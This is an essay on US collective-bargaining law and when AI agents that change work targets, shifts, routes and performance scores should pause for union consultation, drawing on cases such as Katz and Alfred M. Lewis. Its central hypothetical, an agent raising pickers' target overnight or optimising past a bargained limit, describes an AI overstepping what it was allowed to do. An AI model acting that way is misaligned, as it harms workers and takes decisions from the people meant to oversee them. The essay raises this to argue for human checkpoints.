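# Requiring consultation before AI agents change work rules and targets

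## What AI agents can change at work, and the duty to bargain

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on other systems, such as by changing their settings. Companies have begun to use agents to run parts of warehouses and shops. Some of the settings an agent can change control machines, and others are rules for workers, such as how fast or which hours they must work. In the United States, an employer whose workers have a union generally has to bargain before it changes such rules. The tests developed to apply that duty offer a way to decide when an agent should stop and wait for people.

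Suppose a warehouse sets a target of 100 items an hour for its pickers, the workers who collect items for orders. At two one morning, the AI agent that manages the floor forecasts a backlog and raises the target to 108. The day shift finds the new target on its scanners. The shift manager learns of the change from the pickers, and their union learns of it from a complaint. Who should the company have told before the target changed, and would telling them have been enough?

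An agent with access to the right systems could change more than the target. It could reorder a driver's stops or a picker's path through the aisles, redraw the rota, change how a performance score weighs speed against errors, start timing the pauses between scans, or lower the number of missed targets that leads to a warning. Workers would notice some of these changes at once, such as a new route on a driver's screen, but a new weight in a scoring formula may go unnoticed until someone gets a poor review. Changing one setting can also alter the effect of another. If a warehouse warns anyone who falls below 90 per cent of target, raising the target from 100 items an hour to 108 raises the warning line from 90 to just over 97. A picker who averages 95 would now face a warning, even though the agent had not changed the discipline rule.

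### How much agents have decided alone

Agents in real deployments have had less freedom than the one in this example. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon runs in production on two kinds of warehouse work. The system follows standard operating procedures, which are written decision paths with fixed thresholds, and it sees each step only when it reaches it. On robotic conveyors, it compares live readings with the thresholds, traces a fault to its cause and raises an alert or a repair ticket. At one warehouse, it had handled roughly 8,000 triggers, which led to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets.

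Eluna's other job is to process requests about stock that has expired, been damaged or been recalled. It reads the request, checks the inventory records and submits the pick itself, leaving the physical inspection to a worker. This gives it a small amount of real authority, because each submission creates work for someone, and Liu and colleagues note that a mistaken one wastes labour and blocks the queue. They estimate that the agent handles about 94 per cent of these tickets correctly. It takes its thresholds from the procedure, however. A separate agent drafts procedures from documents and interviews with experts, who correct the draft until its results match the expected ones often enough. Neither of Eluna's jobs involves setting the pace or quotas of workers on the floor.

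Amazon announced a pilot of Project Eluna at a Tennessee fulfilment centre for the 2025 holiday season. Operators could ask the system where to shift people to avoid a bottleneck, then follow or ignore its recommendation. MH&L News' *Using Agentic AI to Navigate Complexity in Warehouse Operations* goes further, proposing that an agent could itself decide how to allocate labour across departments in real time and sequence tasks, but it does not report any warehouse using one this way.

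In a San Francisco experiment, an AI agent wrote a work rule. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, leased a shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set prices and hours, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy. Luna then lost track of the policy. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training without taking contractual action. People at Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

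Neither Eluna nor Luna raised a worker's target on its own, and the overnight case is still hypothetical. Broader evidence, though a year old, also suggests that agents have limited autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68 per cent of deployed agents in its survey ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. Sixteen of its 20 case studies used workflows that people had laid out in advance.

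People choose those limits, however. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and restrictions. An operator can adjust it for each task and each tool. In the three common arrangements the review describes, the agent pauses for approval before any consequential action, acts and then has a person inspect the result, or runs freely until a specified risk signal makes it halt and ask. In the warehouse example, the agent may have picked 108, but it could change the target overnight because somebody had given it unconditional permission to write to that field, or had accepted a default that did.

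### The duty to bargain in US law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main federal statute on unions and collective bargaining in private companies. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces it. Under Section 8(a)(5), an employer that refuses to bargain collectively with its employees' representatives commits an unfair labour practice, the Act's term for a violation. Section 8(d), which Congress added in 1947, defines bargaining as the duty of both sides to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith about "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these matters mandatory subjects, because an employer must bargain over them if the Act covers its workers and they have a union.

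Neither passage mentions an employer who keeps attending meetings but changes the rules in the meantime. The Board had treated such unilateral changes as violations for some years before the U.S. Supreme Court considered the question in *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz* (*NLRB v. Katz*, 1962).

The employer was Williamsburg Steel Products, a steel fabrication partnership. In July 1956 the Board certified a union for the company's technical employees, who numbered about 50. The two sides met eleven times between August 1956 and May 1957 without reaching a contract, and during those months the company made three changes on its own.

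In January 1957 the company gave merit raises of between $2 and $10 to 20 employees. In March it cut paid sick leave from ten days a year to five, but raised the number of days employees could carry over from five to ten. In April, shortly after the union turned down its pay offer, the company announced a more generous system of automatic raises. The rejected offer was for $7.50 a week at once and $5 more after each of the first two years for anyone earning under $90. The new system gave the lowest paid $5 every three months. After a year, someone who had started on $50 a week would have gained $20 under the new system, against $12.50 under the offer.

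The company made two arguments in its defense. The first was that the talks had already reached an impasse, the point at which further good-faith bargaining would be futile, and that the union was to blame. The Board found that no impasse existed when the company acted, and the Court accepted that finding. The second, broader argument was that a company negotiating in good faith overall could not violate the duty to bargain merely by acting alone on particular points. The federal appeals court had agreed with this argument and refused to enforce the Board's order.

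The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan reasoned that if a party refuses to discuss a subject at all, there is no need to examine its good faith on that subject. Changing a condition while it is under negotiation is much like refusing to discuss it, because the change is "a circumvention of the duty to negotiate". The Board therefore did not have to prove that the company meant to wreck the talks.

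He then took the three changes in turn. Some employees might see the sick-leave plan as a cut and others as an improvement. If most saw it as an improvement, the company had thrown away something it could have traded, and if most saw it as a cut, the company had made the dispute worse. If they were split, the union's negotiators might stay vague about sick leave to avoid offending half their members. The pay system was simpler. An employer need not open with its best offer, but giving employees more than it has ever offered the union is inconsistent with a sincere wish to reach agreement, and the Court would not allow that even after an impasse.

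The company's best argument was about the merit raises. It had long held merit reviews every quarter or half-year, so it could argue that it was only continuing its past practice. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the raises were not automatic but involved "a large measure of discretion", and that a union could not tell from the outside whether the company had departed from its past practice. The union could therefore insist on bargaining over the procedures and criteria. A union has just as much difficulty detecting a change in practice when an AI agent adjusts targets or scores case by case.

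Two of the three changes in *Katz* raised workers' pay, and the third helped some workers. The employer still violated the law by making the changes on its own, whether or not they left anyone worse off. An agent configured to pause only before changes that look harmful would therefore miss other changes that the legal rule covers.

Brennan left open the possibility that some circumstances might excuse acting alone. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative (Section 8(d) & 8(a)(5))*, the agency's outline for employers, says that the current rule forbids changing a mandatory subject before the parties have bargained to agreement or to an overall impasse. It lists three exceptions: the union is preventing the parties from reaching either point; economic exigencies compel prompt action; or the change is part of a separate event that recurs on a schedule, such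 as an annual pay review, and the employer gives notice and a chance to bargain over it. A backlog that warehouses face in any busy month would be hard to justify as an exigency.

### Notice, consultation, bargaining and consent

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. They differ most in what happens when the workers' side objects.

| | What the employer does before the change | If the workers' side objects |
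| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | States what will change and when | The change can go ahead |
| Consultation | Presents a proposal, hears the workers' representatives and answers them | The employer still decides, once it has answered |
| Bargaining | Negotiates in good faith until agreement or impasse | The change waits; after a genuine impasse the employer may put its offer into effect |
| Consent | Obtains the union's agreement | The change does not happen |

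The Act requires employers to bargain over mandatory subjects and to get the union's consent before modifying a term of an existing contract. The *Katz* opinion refers to an employer acting without first "consulting" the union, but the Court enforced the duty to bargain, which requires more than consultation.

Suppose the agent in the warehouse had messaged the union at two in the morning and applied the new target at six unless someone replied. The union would have had notice and a short time to comment. Authorities disagree about whether notice and a chance to respond can ever be enough during contract talks. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, said in 1992 that an employer could go ahead without an impasse if it had told the union of its plan and let it respond. The Board has declined to adopt that standard. Its general rule, as the Justice Department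 explained in a brief defending the Board in *Visiting Nurses Services v. NLRB*, is that an employer negotiating a contract must do more than give notice and an opportunity to bargain before it changes anything.

Bargaining does not give the union a veto. An employer may bargain hard and, according to the NLRB, may impose terms contained in its last offer after a valid impasse. If the warehouse offered 108 items an hour and talks reached a valid impasse, it could impose a target of 108 but not 112. An agent that kept optimising after the impasse could raise the target above 108 overnight unless someone had entered the offer as a limit.

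### Who owes the duty when software makes the change

Section 8(a)(5) places the duty to bargain on employers, and an AI agent is not an employer. Fortune (2026) reported that even at Luna's shop, where the software did the hiring, the staff formally work for Andon Labs on guaranteed pay. A company that lets an agent change its targets is responsible for those changes, just as it is for changes made by a scheduling program or a new supervisor. Under *Katz*, a violation does not depend on bad faith, so the company could still violate the duty even if no manager intended the new target. This is an inference from the statute and a 1962 case about changes that people made, but it is a modest one.

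Marvin Kaplan, a former chairman of the Board who now advises employers, takes a similar view, which carries some weight because it is inconvenient for his clients. In Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), a law firm's podcast, he said that the Board regulates how employers use AI, not AI itself. If the use affects terms and conditions of employment, a unionised employer has to bargain, and it cannot install the system first and explain the effects afterwards. Kaplan also said that agreeing to a tool does not settle what the employer may do with its output. A company that records how long a delivery truck stops has to bargain over both the recording and whether a stop that is too long or too short can lead to discipline.

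The Act does not require a warehouse without a union to bargain over the new target or to tell anyone about it, though other laws may. A company can still use the doctrine's questions and have its agents pause for consultation where no statute requires it. The people who write an agent's rules should record such a pause as a design decision. An employer can usually drop a pause it adopted voluntarily, but if the pause is there to meet the duty to bargain, the duty remains after the pause is switched off.

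## Which subjects require consultation

The duty to bargain depends on the subject of a change, so anyone reviewing an agent's permissions has to sort the settings it can alter by what they govern. Congress chose the open phrase "terms and conditions of employment" over a list of subjects, and left the Board and the courts to work out what the phrase covers. A 1947 House bill would have limited bargaining to named subjects, and its supporters wanted the duty to be narrow. Its list still included work requirements, discipline and the assignment of work within the bargaining unit, the group of jobs that a union represents. Even under that bill, an agent that raised a picker's target would have been changing a bargainable subject.

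### Labour costs and the direction of the business

In July 1959 Fibreboard, a paper manufacturer, told the union for the maintenance workers at its plant in Emeryville, California, that a contractor would take over their jobs. The union's contract had four days left, and the company said negotiating a new one would be pointless. The contractor charged its costs plus $2,250 a month. Fibreboard expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely by eliminating fringe benefits, rearranging schedules, enforcing stricter work quotas and supervising people more closely.

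In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union before contracting out work at its plant. Chief Justice Warren reasoned that bargaining would not much restrict the company's freedom to run its business, because the same work would continue in the same plant, with no new capital and no change in the basic operation. The company also wanted to cut labour costs, an issue that employers and unions had long negotiated. The union was entitled to a chance to match the contractor's savings without first proving that it could.

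Justice Stewart, writing for himself and two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought parts of Warren's opinion too broad. He counted hours, the amount of work expected in those hours, rest periods and safety practices among the most obvious conditions of employment. He thought decisions about advertising, product design, financing and sales affect jobs too indirectly to count as such conditions. He placed investment in labour-saving machinery "at the core of entrepreneurial control", so a company need not bargain over it even if it ends jobs. On Stewart's reasoning, a company could probably buy a warehouse agent without bargaining, but it would have to bargain over the hourly target the agent sets.

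The Court adopted much of this reasoning 17 years later in a case about First National Maintenance, a company that supplied cleaners to Greenpark, a Brooklyn nursing home. Greenpark paid the company's labour costs plus a weekly fee. The fee had fallen from $500 to $250, and the company was losing money there. When Greenpark refused to restore the old fee, the company ended the contract and dismissed about 35 workers on three days' notice. Their union, which had won an election that spring, asked for a delay to bargain, and the company refused.

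Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Supreme Court in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) divided management decisions into three groups. Decisions in the first group, such as those about advertising, product design and financing, have only an indirect effect on employment. Those in the second, such as production quotas, work rules and the order of layoffs, are almost exclusively about the relationship between employer and employee. The company's decision to end its contract with the Greenpark nursing home belonged to the third group, because it eliminated jobs but depended on whether the contract was profitable.

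For decisions like the one to leave Greenpark, Blackmun weighed the benefit of bargaining against the burden on the business. He thought a union would mostly try to delay or stop a closure, while management might need speed, flexibility and secrecy. The Court held that an employer need not bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons. The employer must still bargain "at a meaningful time" over the consequences, such as severance pay, in what lawyers call effects bargaining.

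Blackmun's opinion gives little support for applying the same balance to an agent's overnight target, though a company might want to because an agent's main advantage is speed. He applied the balance to decisions that determine whether jobs continue to exist, and he had already named production quotas as an example of something that belongs to the employment relationship.

In *Otis Elevator* (1984), the Board turned the two Supreme Court decisions into a general rule. The company had moved research work from New Jersey to Connecticut. The Board said the critical factor was whether a decision was based on labour costs or on a change in the nature or direction of the business. It found that Otis was reorganising its business and had no duty to bargain over the move.

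That test depends on the employer's reasons, which a union can rarely see. In a 1991 case about the meatpacker Dubuque Packing, the Board put more of the burden of proof on employers that relocate work. Once the Board's lawyers show that the employer moved the work without a basic change in its operation, the employer must justify acting alone. It can show, for example, that labour costs played no part or that no concession from the union could have changed its mind. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld this approach in 1993. In 2003 it ruled against Regal Cinemas, which had attributed its projectionists' layoffs to new technology. Regal had installed the technology years before the layoffs, and the court concluded that the company was simply cutting labour costs.

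### Quotas at a Phoenix warehouse

An employer's motive matters much less when it changes a production quota. A dispute at a grocery warehouse in Phoenix, Arizona, shows why, and it resembles what an agent might do to the pickers.

Alfred M. Lewis, Inc. ran four wholesale warehouses. Its "order runners" drove lift trucks through the aisles, collected the items on an order and left them at a loading dock. The runners in Phoenix had been slower than those elsewhere for several years. In early 1975 the company tried informal counselling, and in March it introduced a formal programme for anyone whose output was 5 per cent or more below the crew average. Supervisors had to speak to these runners every night and keep a written record. They were instructed to present the talks as help, and not to mention standards, warnings or suspension.

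In July the company began disciplining runners who fell below 95 per cent of the crew average. The first and second weeks below that line each brought an oral warning and counselling, the third brought a three-day suspension, and the fourth brought discharge. In August the company stopped letting runners have a union representative at counselling and disciplinary meetings. By the end of December it had suspended ten people and discharged three. The following March it dropped the crew average and adopted "engineered standards", quotas based on engineering studies.

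The company did not bargain over any of this. Its first quota could also rise without further decision by a manager. Suppose five runners collect 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 items an hour. The average is 100, the quota is 95, and only the slowest runner falls below it. If the company discharges that runner, the average of the other four is 102.5 and the quota rises to about 97.4. The runner who collects 95 now falls short too, despite working at the same speed as before.

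The union challenged each suspension and discharge through the contract's grievance procedure and took the first two cases to arbitration, where it lost both. The arbitrator found the quotas reasonable and said the company could introduce them without bargaining. The union then gave up on arbitration, but individual employees filed charges with the Board, which ruled against the company.

The company asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to overturn the Board's order. In *Alfred M. Lewis, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote in the court's opinion that, apart from wages and hours, production quotas "are among the most important of the conditions ...". Quotas and the penalties for missing them are therefore both mandatory subjects. The number of rooms a hotel housekeeper must clean, at issue decades later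 at the Hilton Anchorage, is the same kind of quota.

The company said the grievance procedure had been a form of bargaining. Kennedy rejected this because the arbitrator had considered whether the policy was fair only after it was in force. The union had a right to comment, object and make suggestions before the company acted. If an employer could impose a quota first and defend it at a hearing later, little would be left of the duty to bargain. The same objection applies to an appeal button that lets a picker contest a target after an agent has raised it. The button may correct individual mistakes, but it gives the union no say in whether the target should rise.

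The company had told the union about the engineered standards in advance, but that was not enough. The Board found that the company intended to impose them whatever the union said and had not offered to bargain, and the court accepted that finding. The judge who first heard the case for the Board had excused the company because he did not think the new standards differed materially from the crew average. Kennedy said the size of the change made no difference, because the company had imposed the original system unlawfully. An employer cannot use a quota it never bargained over as a lawful starting point for small adjustments.

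The Board ordered the company to withdraw the engineered quotas and the disciplinary system, reinstate the people it had discharged under them, pay their lost wages and clear their files. The company objected that it had good cause to discipline these people because they had worked too slowly. The court upheld the remedy because the company had violated the law in setting the quotas they missed. A company whose AI agent sets a target unlawfully could face the same claim from every worker it disciplines for missing that target.

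The court set aside only one part of the Board's decision. Runners had a right to a representative at counselling sessions, where supervisors asked why their output was low and the answers could be used to discipline them, but not at meetings where a manager just announced a penalty. Even so, the company should have bargained before it withdrew its policy of allowing representatives at both.

### How the employer uses a number

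At Phoenix the crew average became a condition of employment because people could lose their jobs for falling below it. To plan the day, employers also use estimates of how long work takes, and these may have no consequences for workers. This difference was central to a dispute at the US Postal Service.

In 1998 the Postal Service issued new guidelines for inspecting its roughly 220,000 vehicles. The guidelines estimated the time for each inspection, such as one and a half hours for a basic check of an administrative vehicle and two hours for a fuller one. The American Postal Workers Union (APWU) complained that mechanics would have to do more work in the same time or less. The union's contract required the Postal Service to give 60 days' notice of any handbook or manual change that directly related to wages, hours or working conditions, and it had given none.

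One of the two managers who testified for the Postal Service said that a "habitual offender" who kept exceeding the estimates could be disciplined. The other said that the estimates were only a point of reference and that exceeding them could never justify discipline by itself. The arbitrator, Shyam Das (2009), relied on the second account as the Postal Service's official position. He found no proof that anyone had been disciplined for missing an estimate, and no convincing evidence that managers used the estimates to set staffing levels. He concluded that the estimates did not directly relate to working conditions, so the Postal Service did not have to notify the union.

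The Postal Service won the case by arguing that the estimates were only for scheduling, and Das held it to that argument. He ruled that managers could not discipline a mechanic for exceeding the estimates, however often it happened. They also could not use the estimates to judge anyone's pace of work, or routinely make mechanics explain why a job had taken longer. Das issued the award in May 2009, although APWU's *Vehicle Maintenance Estimated Repair Times Cannot Be Used for Discipline* (2026) calls it recent.

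Das contrasted the estimates with the time standards for letter carriers. Nobody disputed that those were work standards, because the Postal Service used them to evaluate routes and discipline people. He also mentioned an earlier dispute in which the Postal Service admitted using estimated maintenance times for mail-processing machines to decide how many staff it needed. In that case, he sent several contested estimates back so that the two sides could "jointly validate" them (APWU, 2025).

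An arbitrator's reading of one contract does not bind the Board, and Das might have ruled differently on a different record. Still, the award shows that how a number is used can matter as well as its value, which a list of an agent's settings could easily miss. Suppose the warehouse agent predicts that a picker will collect 108 items an hour and uses the figure to decide when trucks should arrive. That looks like scheduling. If the agent then copies the figure into the pickers' performance scores, it has created a quota without changing the number. A company that wants to keep an estimate out of bargaining therefore has to control which other systems can read it.

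Calling the response "coaching" does not necessarily solve the problem, because what happens to workers who do not improve after coaching matters more than the name. Marvin Kaplan, the former Board chairman, suggested in the Jackson Lewis podcast that an employer could state in writing that a 20 per cent fall in productivity would lead to coaching and training and would not be grounds for discipline. That is clearer than leaving the consequences open, but the Phoenix company also described its nightly talks as help, and the Board found that they were a first stage of discipline.

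### Scores, assignments and monitoring

The criteria in a performance score are bargainable when the score affects pay or discipline. *Katz* supports this for pay, and the Phoenix decision supports it for the standards that lead to warnings and dismissal. Together they would cover an agent's decision to give speed more weight in either kind of score, even if the agent did not change the pay scale or the disciplinary rules. A score that managers use only to forecast how many orders will be ready by noon is closer to the Postal Service's estimates.

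Employers must also bargain over some decisions about who does which work. Stewart noted in *Fibreboard* that assigning work among eligible groups within a plant was already a recognised subject of compulsory bargaining. This would cover an agent that moved all the heavy lifting from one job classification to another. It would probably not cover every instruction about which of two pickers should take the next order. The Ninth Circuit limited the duty to matters that "materially or significantly" affect terms of employment, and one more order in an ordinary shift would rarely do that.

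Monitoring has produced more recent disputes. In a 1997 case about Colgate-Palmolive, the Board held that employers must bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. In September 2025 Michael Rosas, an administrative law judge for the Board, applied this duty to cameras in company vehicles. He ruled that InfraSource Services, which installs gas pipelines, had acted unlawfully by installing the cameras without bargaining with two unions (Bloomberg Law, *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says*, 2025). *NLRB Judge Dings Pipeline Co. For Forcing Cams On Workers* (Campbell, 2025) reports that he also found the company had unlawfully punished workers for covering the lenses.

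InfraSource challenged the judge's ruling before the Board in December 2025. The docket in the NLRB's *InfraSource Services, LLC* lists the case as open, with the last brief dated January 2026, so the ruling is not yet Board precedent. But it is consistent with the Board's December 2024 decision on cameras inside a waste company's trucks, which Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers* (2024) describes.

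An agent may be able to start monitoring people without new equipment. A warehouse's scanners already record when a picker scans each item, so an agent could calculate the pauses between scans from data the company has kept for years. The company could argue that nothing has changed because the scanners and the records are the same. The union could answer that nobody used to measure pauses and that pickers now have to account for them. Kaplan's advice that employers bargain over both the recording and the use of the recorded data supports the union's argument, especially if long pauses can lead to discipline. The company has a better argument if it removes the pickers' names and uses the data only to find congested aisles.

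### Routes and prices

Management has a good case for deciding routes and prices alone. An agent may revise a delivery route dozens of times a day because of traffic, cancelled orders or a broken-down van, and it may change prices even more often. No union could negotiate each revision before it took effect. Requiring employers to try would let the union use delay as leverage in other disputes, which is one of the dangers Blackmun saw in bargaining over closures. Employers also need to know in advance when they may act, and they could not know this if the rule depended on the distant consequences of every price. Stewart listed sales among the decisions that affect jobs too indirectly to require bargaining, and the effect of pricing seems at least as indirect.

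This argument works well for prices. Suppose an agent cuts the price of a popular kettle and orders for it double. Management can handle the extra warehouse work by hiring temporary staff, offering overtime, delivering later or making the pickers work faster. The price cut does not determine which of these happens. If the agent responds by raising the target from 100 items an hour to 108, the employer has to bargain over the target but not over the price.

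Routes are harder because a route can set the workload directly. A driver who makes 120 stops in an eight-hour shift makes 15 an hour. If an agent puts the same 120 stops in a better order, the driver may be no worse off. If it finds a shorter path and uses the time saved to add 12 stops, the driver has to make 16.5 stops an hour. The software may label both changes "route optimisation", but the second raises the amount of work expected in a shift, which Stewart considered one of the most obvious conditions of employment. A route could also move a driver's break, extend the shift or send the driver down a road where parking is dangerous.

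It therefore makes sense to classify routing changes by how they affect the driver. Management can keep control of the order of stops as long as the number of stops, the hours, the breaks and the safety conditions stay within what the employer and the union have settled. A change that pushes any of these outside that range should count as a change in working conditions. This is an inference from the decisions on quotas and hours, and it would need testing in a case about routing software. An employer could fairly object that the number of stops alone is a poor measure of workload, since twelve extra parcels for one office building may take less time than two extra farms.

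The distinction also helps with effects bargaining. A company that has no duty to bargain over its prices could still offer to negotiate once, in advance, over how the warehouse will handle surges in orders. The two sides might agree to use overtime first and leave targets unchanged. The agent could then keep changing prices by the hour.

### When an agent replaces workers

The law is least certain when a company uses AI to do the work of people it then lays off. The company has to bargain over the effects of the layoffs, but by then it may already have made the most important decision. Whether it must also bargain over the decision to replace people depends largely on its reasons. A company that has software do the same work more cheaply resembles Fibreboard with its contractor. A company that uses AI to make a product it could not make before has a stronger argument that it is changing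 the direction of its business, but many companies will do some of both.

The Board twice required bargaining before an employer automated printing work, but those rulings do not settle the matter because they came before *First National Maintenance*. In that case, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over automation, saying in a footnote that decisions to automate had to be considered on their own facts.

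Under one proposal for AI layoffs, the Board would consider cause instead of motive, asking whether the introduction of AI directly caused the layoffs or was expected to. In one version, proof of this would be enough to require bargaining. In a milder version, it would create a presumption that bargaining is required, which the employer could rebut by showing that labour costs played no part in its decision. The proposal has a practical advantage, because a union can see that jobs disappeared when a system arrived but cannot easily discover the directors' motives for buying it.

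The strict version is hard to reconcile with *First National Maintenance*. Ending the Greenpark contract directly caused about 35 people to lose their jobs, yet the Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision. The milder version fits the precedents better and resembles the Board's approach to relocated work, but it would still leave gaps. An employer could install an agent, stop replacing people who left and never lay anyone off. It could also wait, as Regal did, and argue that the eventual layoffs had some other cause. A test that works only after jobs are lost would come too late to protect bargaining beforehand, so much would depend on how the Board treated forecasts of job losses.

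The causal test would be a step backwards for production targets, because a quota is already bargainable whether or not anyone loses a job, and whatever the employer's reasons. When the warehouse agent raises the target from 100 to 108, the union should not have to show that the increase caused layoffs or even made anyone worse off, since *Katz* covered improvements as well as cuts. Asking about cause is more useful for settings that affect workers less directly. If the company says a new route doesn't change drivers' workload, comparing their stops and hours before and after can show whether it did.

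### A table of subjects

The classification of quotas is more secure than that of monitoring. It has the support of the Ninth Circuit's decision and a plain, if passing, statement by the Supreme Court. The rules on monitoring come more from the Board, whose membership has changed. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two nominees, one of whom gave the Board a third Republican member. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the Board would start rethinking precedents that favour unions. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the new majority reversed a precedent for the first time in September, though that precedent concerned discipline for outbursts, not the subjects of bargaining.

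The table applies to US private employers whose workers have a union, before any contract term changes the position.

| Status | What an agent might change | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargainable | Output targets, and the thresholds for warnings and suspension | They set the work expected and the penalty for falling short |
| Bargainable | Shifts, working hours and breaks | They are hours or basic conditions of work |
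| Bargainable | Scoring criteria that affect pay or discipline | They decide who receives a raise or a warning |
| Bargainable | Assignment of work between groups of employees, and the order of layoffs | Both have long been subjects of bargaining |
| Bargainable | New cameras that monitor workers, and the use of recordings in discipline | The Board treats surveillance as a working condition |
| Bargainable only in its effects | Closing a depot or dropping a customer for purely economic reasons | The employer may decide alone but must bargain over the consequences for workers |
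| Management's own | Prices, advertising and product range | Their effect on employment is indirect |
| Management's own | Machine settings and maintenance intervals that leave workload and safety unchanged | They govern equipment |
| Unsettled | Routes that alter the number of stops, hours or breaks | The decisions on workload point towards bargaining, but they did not concern routing software |
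| Unsettled | New analysis of data that the employer already collects | The answer may depend on whether the results affect individual workers |
| Unsettled | Time estimates used only for scheduling or staffing | Das allowed estimates for scheduling under one contract, and treated staffing as a different use |
| Unsettled | Replacing employees with AI for mixed reasons | The Supreme Court left automation open |

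## When continual adjustment counts as a change

An employer has to bargain over an output target only when it changes the target. If a manager raises the target once a year, everyone can see the change. An agent may recalculate it every hour, sometimes by applying an existing rule to new data and sometimes in a way that amounts to a new rule. Whoever configures the agent has to be able to tell the two apart.

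### Practices of regular change

Under labour law, a change is a departure from workers' existing terms, which include more than the written contract. If an employer does something regularly for long enough, it becomes a past practice, which counts as a term of employment. Regular changes can themselves be a past practice. If a company has raised pay by 2 per cent every January for ten years, another such raise does not change its terms, but stopping the raises would. The federal appeals court in Washington said in 1981 that an employer must keep granting automatic raises during contract talks unless it first gives the union notice and a chance to bargain. By the same reasoning, a warehouse might have to bargain before switching off a formula that had long lowered the pickers' target on days with heavy goods.

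The employer has to prove that the practice exists. In *Wendt Corporation* (2023), the NLRB explained that the employer must have acted so regularly and frequently that employees could reasonably expect the practice to continue. The clearest example is an action repeated every year for many years. DuPont met the standard by changing its health plan every year from 1996 to 2002. Caterpillar failed to meet the standard because it did not specify how many changes it had made or how often.

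An agent that adjusts a target every hour makes more than 2,000 adjustments in three months, which would be frequent enough, but three months might be too short a history. The successful employers had years of history, and workers who have lived with a system for one quarter have little reason to think it permanent. The Board also does not let an employer defend a unilateral change by pointing to similar changes it made before its workers had a union, so a newly unionised warehouse would do better to bring the agent's rules to the first contract talks than to rely on the agent's history.

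### How much discretion a practice can contain

Regular adjustments still count as a change if the employer decides each one afresh, as the company in *Katz* did with its merit raises. In 2017 the Board read that part of *Katz* narrowly in *Raytheon Network Centric Systems*. Raytheon had altered its employees' health benefits for 11 straight years under a management-rights clause, a contract term that reserves listed decisions to the employer. After the contract expired, Raytheon made further changes without bargaining.

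The Board's majority ruled for Raytheon, holding that an employer could keep making discretionary changes if they were similar "in kind and degree" to its earlier ones. The majority thought this would keep labour relations stable, since an employer that carries on as usual has not disturbed anything. It treated the *Katz* passage on discretion as an observation about the merit raises in that case. The two dissenters replied that discretion was the whole point of the passage.

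Raytheon's side had a sensible argument, because employees who have seen their health plan change every autumn expect it to change again. But the test favoured erratic employers, since the more widely a company's past decisions had varied, the more it could do next without departing from them. An agent that had moved a target between 85 and 115 since its first week would have had more freedom than one that had stayed close to 100.

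The Board abandoned the test in August 2023 in two cases decided on the same day. In one, Wendt Corporation had temporarily laid off ten employees in February 2018 while negotiating its first contract with their union. The company said it had always laid people off when work was slow, and cited layoffs in 2001, 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2015. The 2002 and 2003 layoffs involved three people in total. The Board had already ruled against the company once, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the question back because the Board had not properly considered all five layoffs.

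The company lost even with all five counted. It had laid people off in only five of 17 years and had twice gone five full years without a layoff, so employees could not have expected regular layoffs. That would have settled the case even under the *Raytheon* test, but the majority also overruled the test because it conflicted with *Katz*. It gave the company's unlimited discretion as a second reason the layoffs were unlawful. Borrowing from a Ninth Circuit decision, it said the key question was whether an "established formula containing variables beyond the employer's immediate influence" had determined the change. Kaplan, then a member of the Board, agreed that the layoffs were unlawful but thought the majority should not have overruled *Raytheon*.

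The companion case is closer to what an agent might do with a rota. Tecnocap, which makes metal lids for glass containers, had a contract that provided for a 40-hour week in three eight-hour shifts and gave management some room to adjust the schedule to production needs. Between October 2018 and August 2020 the company used shifts of 10 or 10.25 hours for more than 31 weeks in total. The contract expired partway through, in September 2019.

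In April 2020 Tecnocap proposed 12-hour shifts to limit the spread of Covid-19, but dropped the idea when the union objected. In August it imposed them to increase output, five days a week for seven weeks. In 30 years of union representation, the company had never required shifts that long. The union proposed basing the length of shifts on the number of critical production lines, and asking for volunteers before assigning anyone. The company did not respond, and imposed 11-hour shifts in November and more 12-hour shifts the following year.

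An administrative law judge cleared Tecnocap under *Raytheon*, reasoning that the company had always altered shifts in widely varying ways. In the NLRB's *Tecnocap LLC* (2023), the Board reversed her on this point. The company had no practice of 12-hour shifts. It also had no criteria for deciding when a heavy workload called for 12 hours instead of 10, so the union could not tell its members when the long shifts would start or stop. The Board also overruled the part of *Raytheon* that *Wendt* had left standing, so a practice that developed under a management-rights clause no longer lets the employer act alone after the contract expires. The agency explained in its announcement, *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain* (2023), that the old rule had discouraged unions from agreeing to such clauses. Kaplan dissented.

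Both decisions concern periods when the parties are negotiating and have no contract in force. They remained binding in September 2026, although Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* lists them among six precedents that the Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, intends to challenge when she can. Carey's *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) tells the agency's regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing law. An agent set up today therefore has to satisfy the 2023 rules.

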